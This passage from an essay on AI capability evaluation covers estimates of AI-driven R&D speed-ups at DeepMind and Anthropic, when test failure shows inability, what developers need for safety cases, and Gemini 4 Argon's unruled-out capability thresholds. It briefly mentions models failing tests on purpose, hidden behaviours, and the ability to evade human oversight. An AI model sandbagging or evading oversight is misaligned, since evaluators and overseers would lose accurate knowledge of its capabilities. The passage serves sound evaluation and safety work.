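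His remarks are consistent with the October figures. A true speed-up of 30% could easily have produced a non-significant result and still been large enough for him to notice. By the time he spoke, the company had also released more Gemini 4 models. But he gave no measurement, and the head of a company has reasons to advertise its progress. His remarks are therefore only weak evidence of a large speed-up, and the October result is only weak evidence against one.

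METR did find a speed-up at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear when METR included unreleased models. Anthropic's speed-up may differ from DeepMind's, but the low end of METR's interval is a 30% speed-up, the same size as the one DeepMind found and could not distinguish from zero.

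### When failure is good evidence of inability

Failure is strong evidence of inability when a system with the ability would almost certainly have succeeded. As with planted behaviours, evaluators can check this by giving the test to a system known to have the ability. They can also test simpler skills that the task requires. For example, a model that cannot read a circuit diagram cannot use one to repair a circuit. Failure to read the diagram is more convincing evidence than failure on the whole repair, which could have many causes.

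Developers who argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot cause a certain kind of harm first have to identify what someone would need the model to do, and then show that it fails at those tasks or at easier versions. Their testers need at least as much skill, time and computing power as a likely attacker. The testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal could hide an ability that an attacker might unlock. If the model could be failing on purpose, as some models with hidden behaviours do, the developers have to rule that out. They also need a margin of safety, since users may find better prompts and tools after the release.

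As models improve, it is getting harder to conclude that they cannot do a task. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of its critical capability levels, the thresholds at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. For Gemini 4 Argon, the company wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model would be approaching several thresholds without safeguards, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*. These thresholds concerned help with cyberattacks, dangerous biological information and the ability to evade human oversight.

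DeepMind added safeguards even though it had only failed to rule out the ability, which is not the same as finding it. Once a developer cannot rule out an ability, it has to argue that its safeguards work, not that the model is incapable. Google DeepMind (2025) requires a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risks before it releases a model that has reached a relevant critical level.

No developer could prove that a model has no dangerous capabilities. A single verified success proves that a capability exists, but the upper bound on the success rate stays above zero after any number of failures. A critic can also always suggest another prompt, another tool or a longer attempt, but one who answers every failed test this way is making a claim that no evidence could count against.

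Critics and regulators can ask a developer to show something more specific, such as that a team of experts with a stated budget and a month for each attempt would succeed less than 1% of the time. Even showing this at the 95% confidence level would take 299 independent attempts that all fail, which is practical for short automated tests but not for month-long attempts by experts. For those, the developer would have to rely on a few well-designed tests that a capable model would very probably pass.
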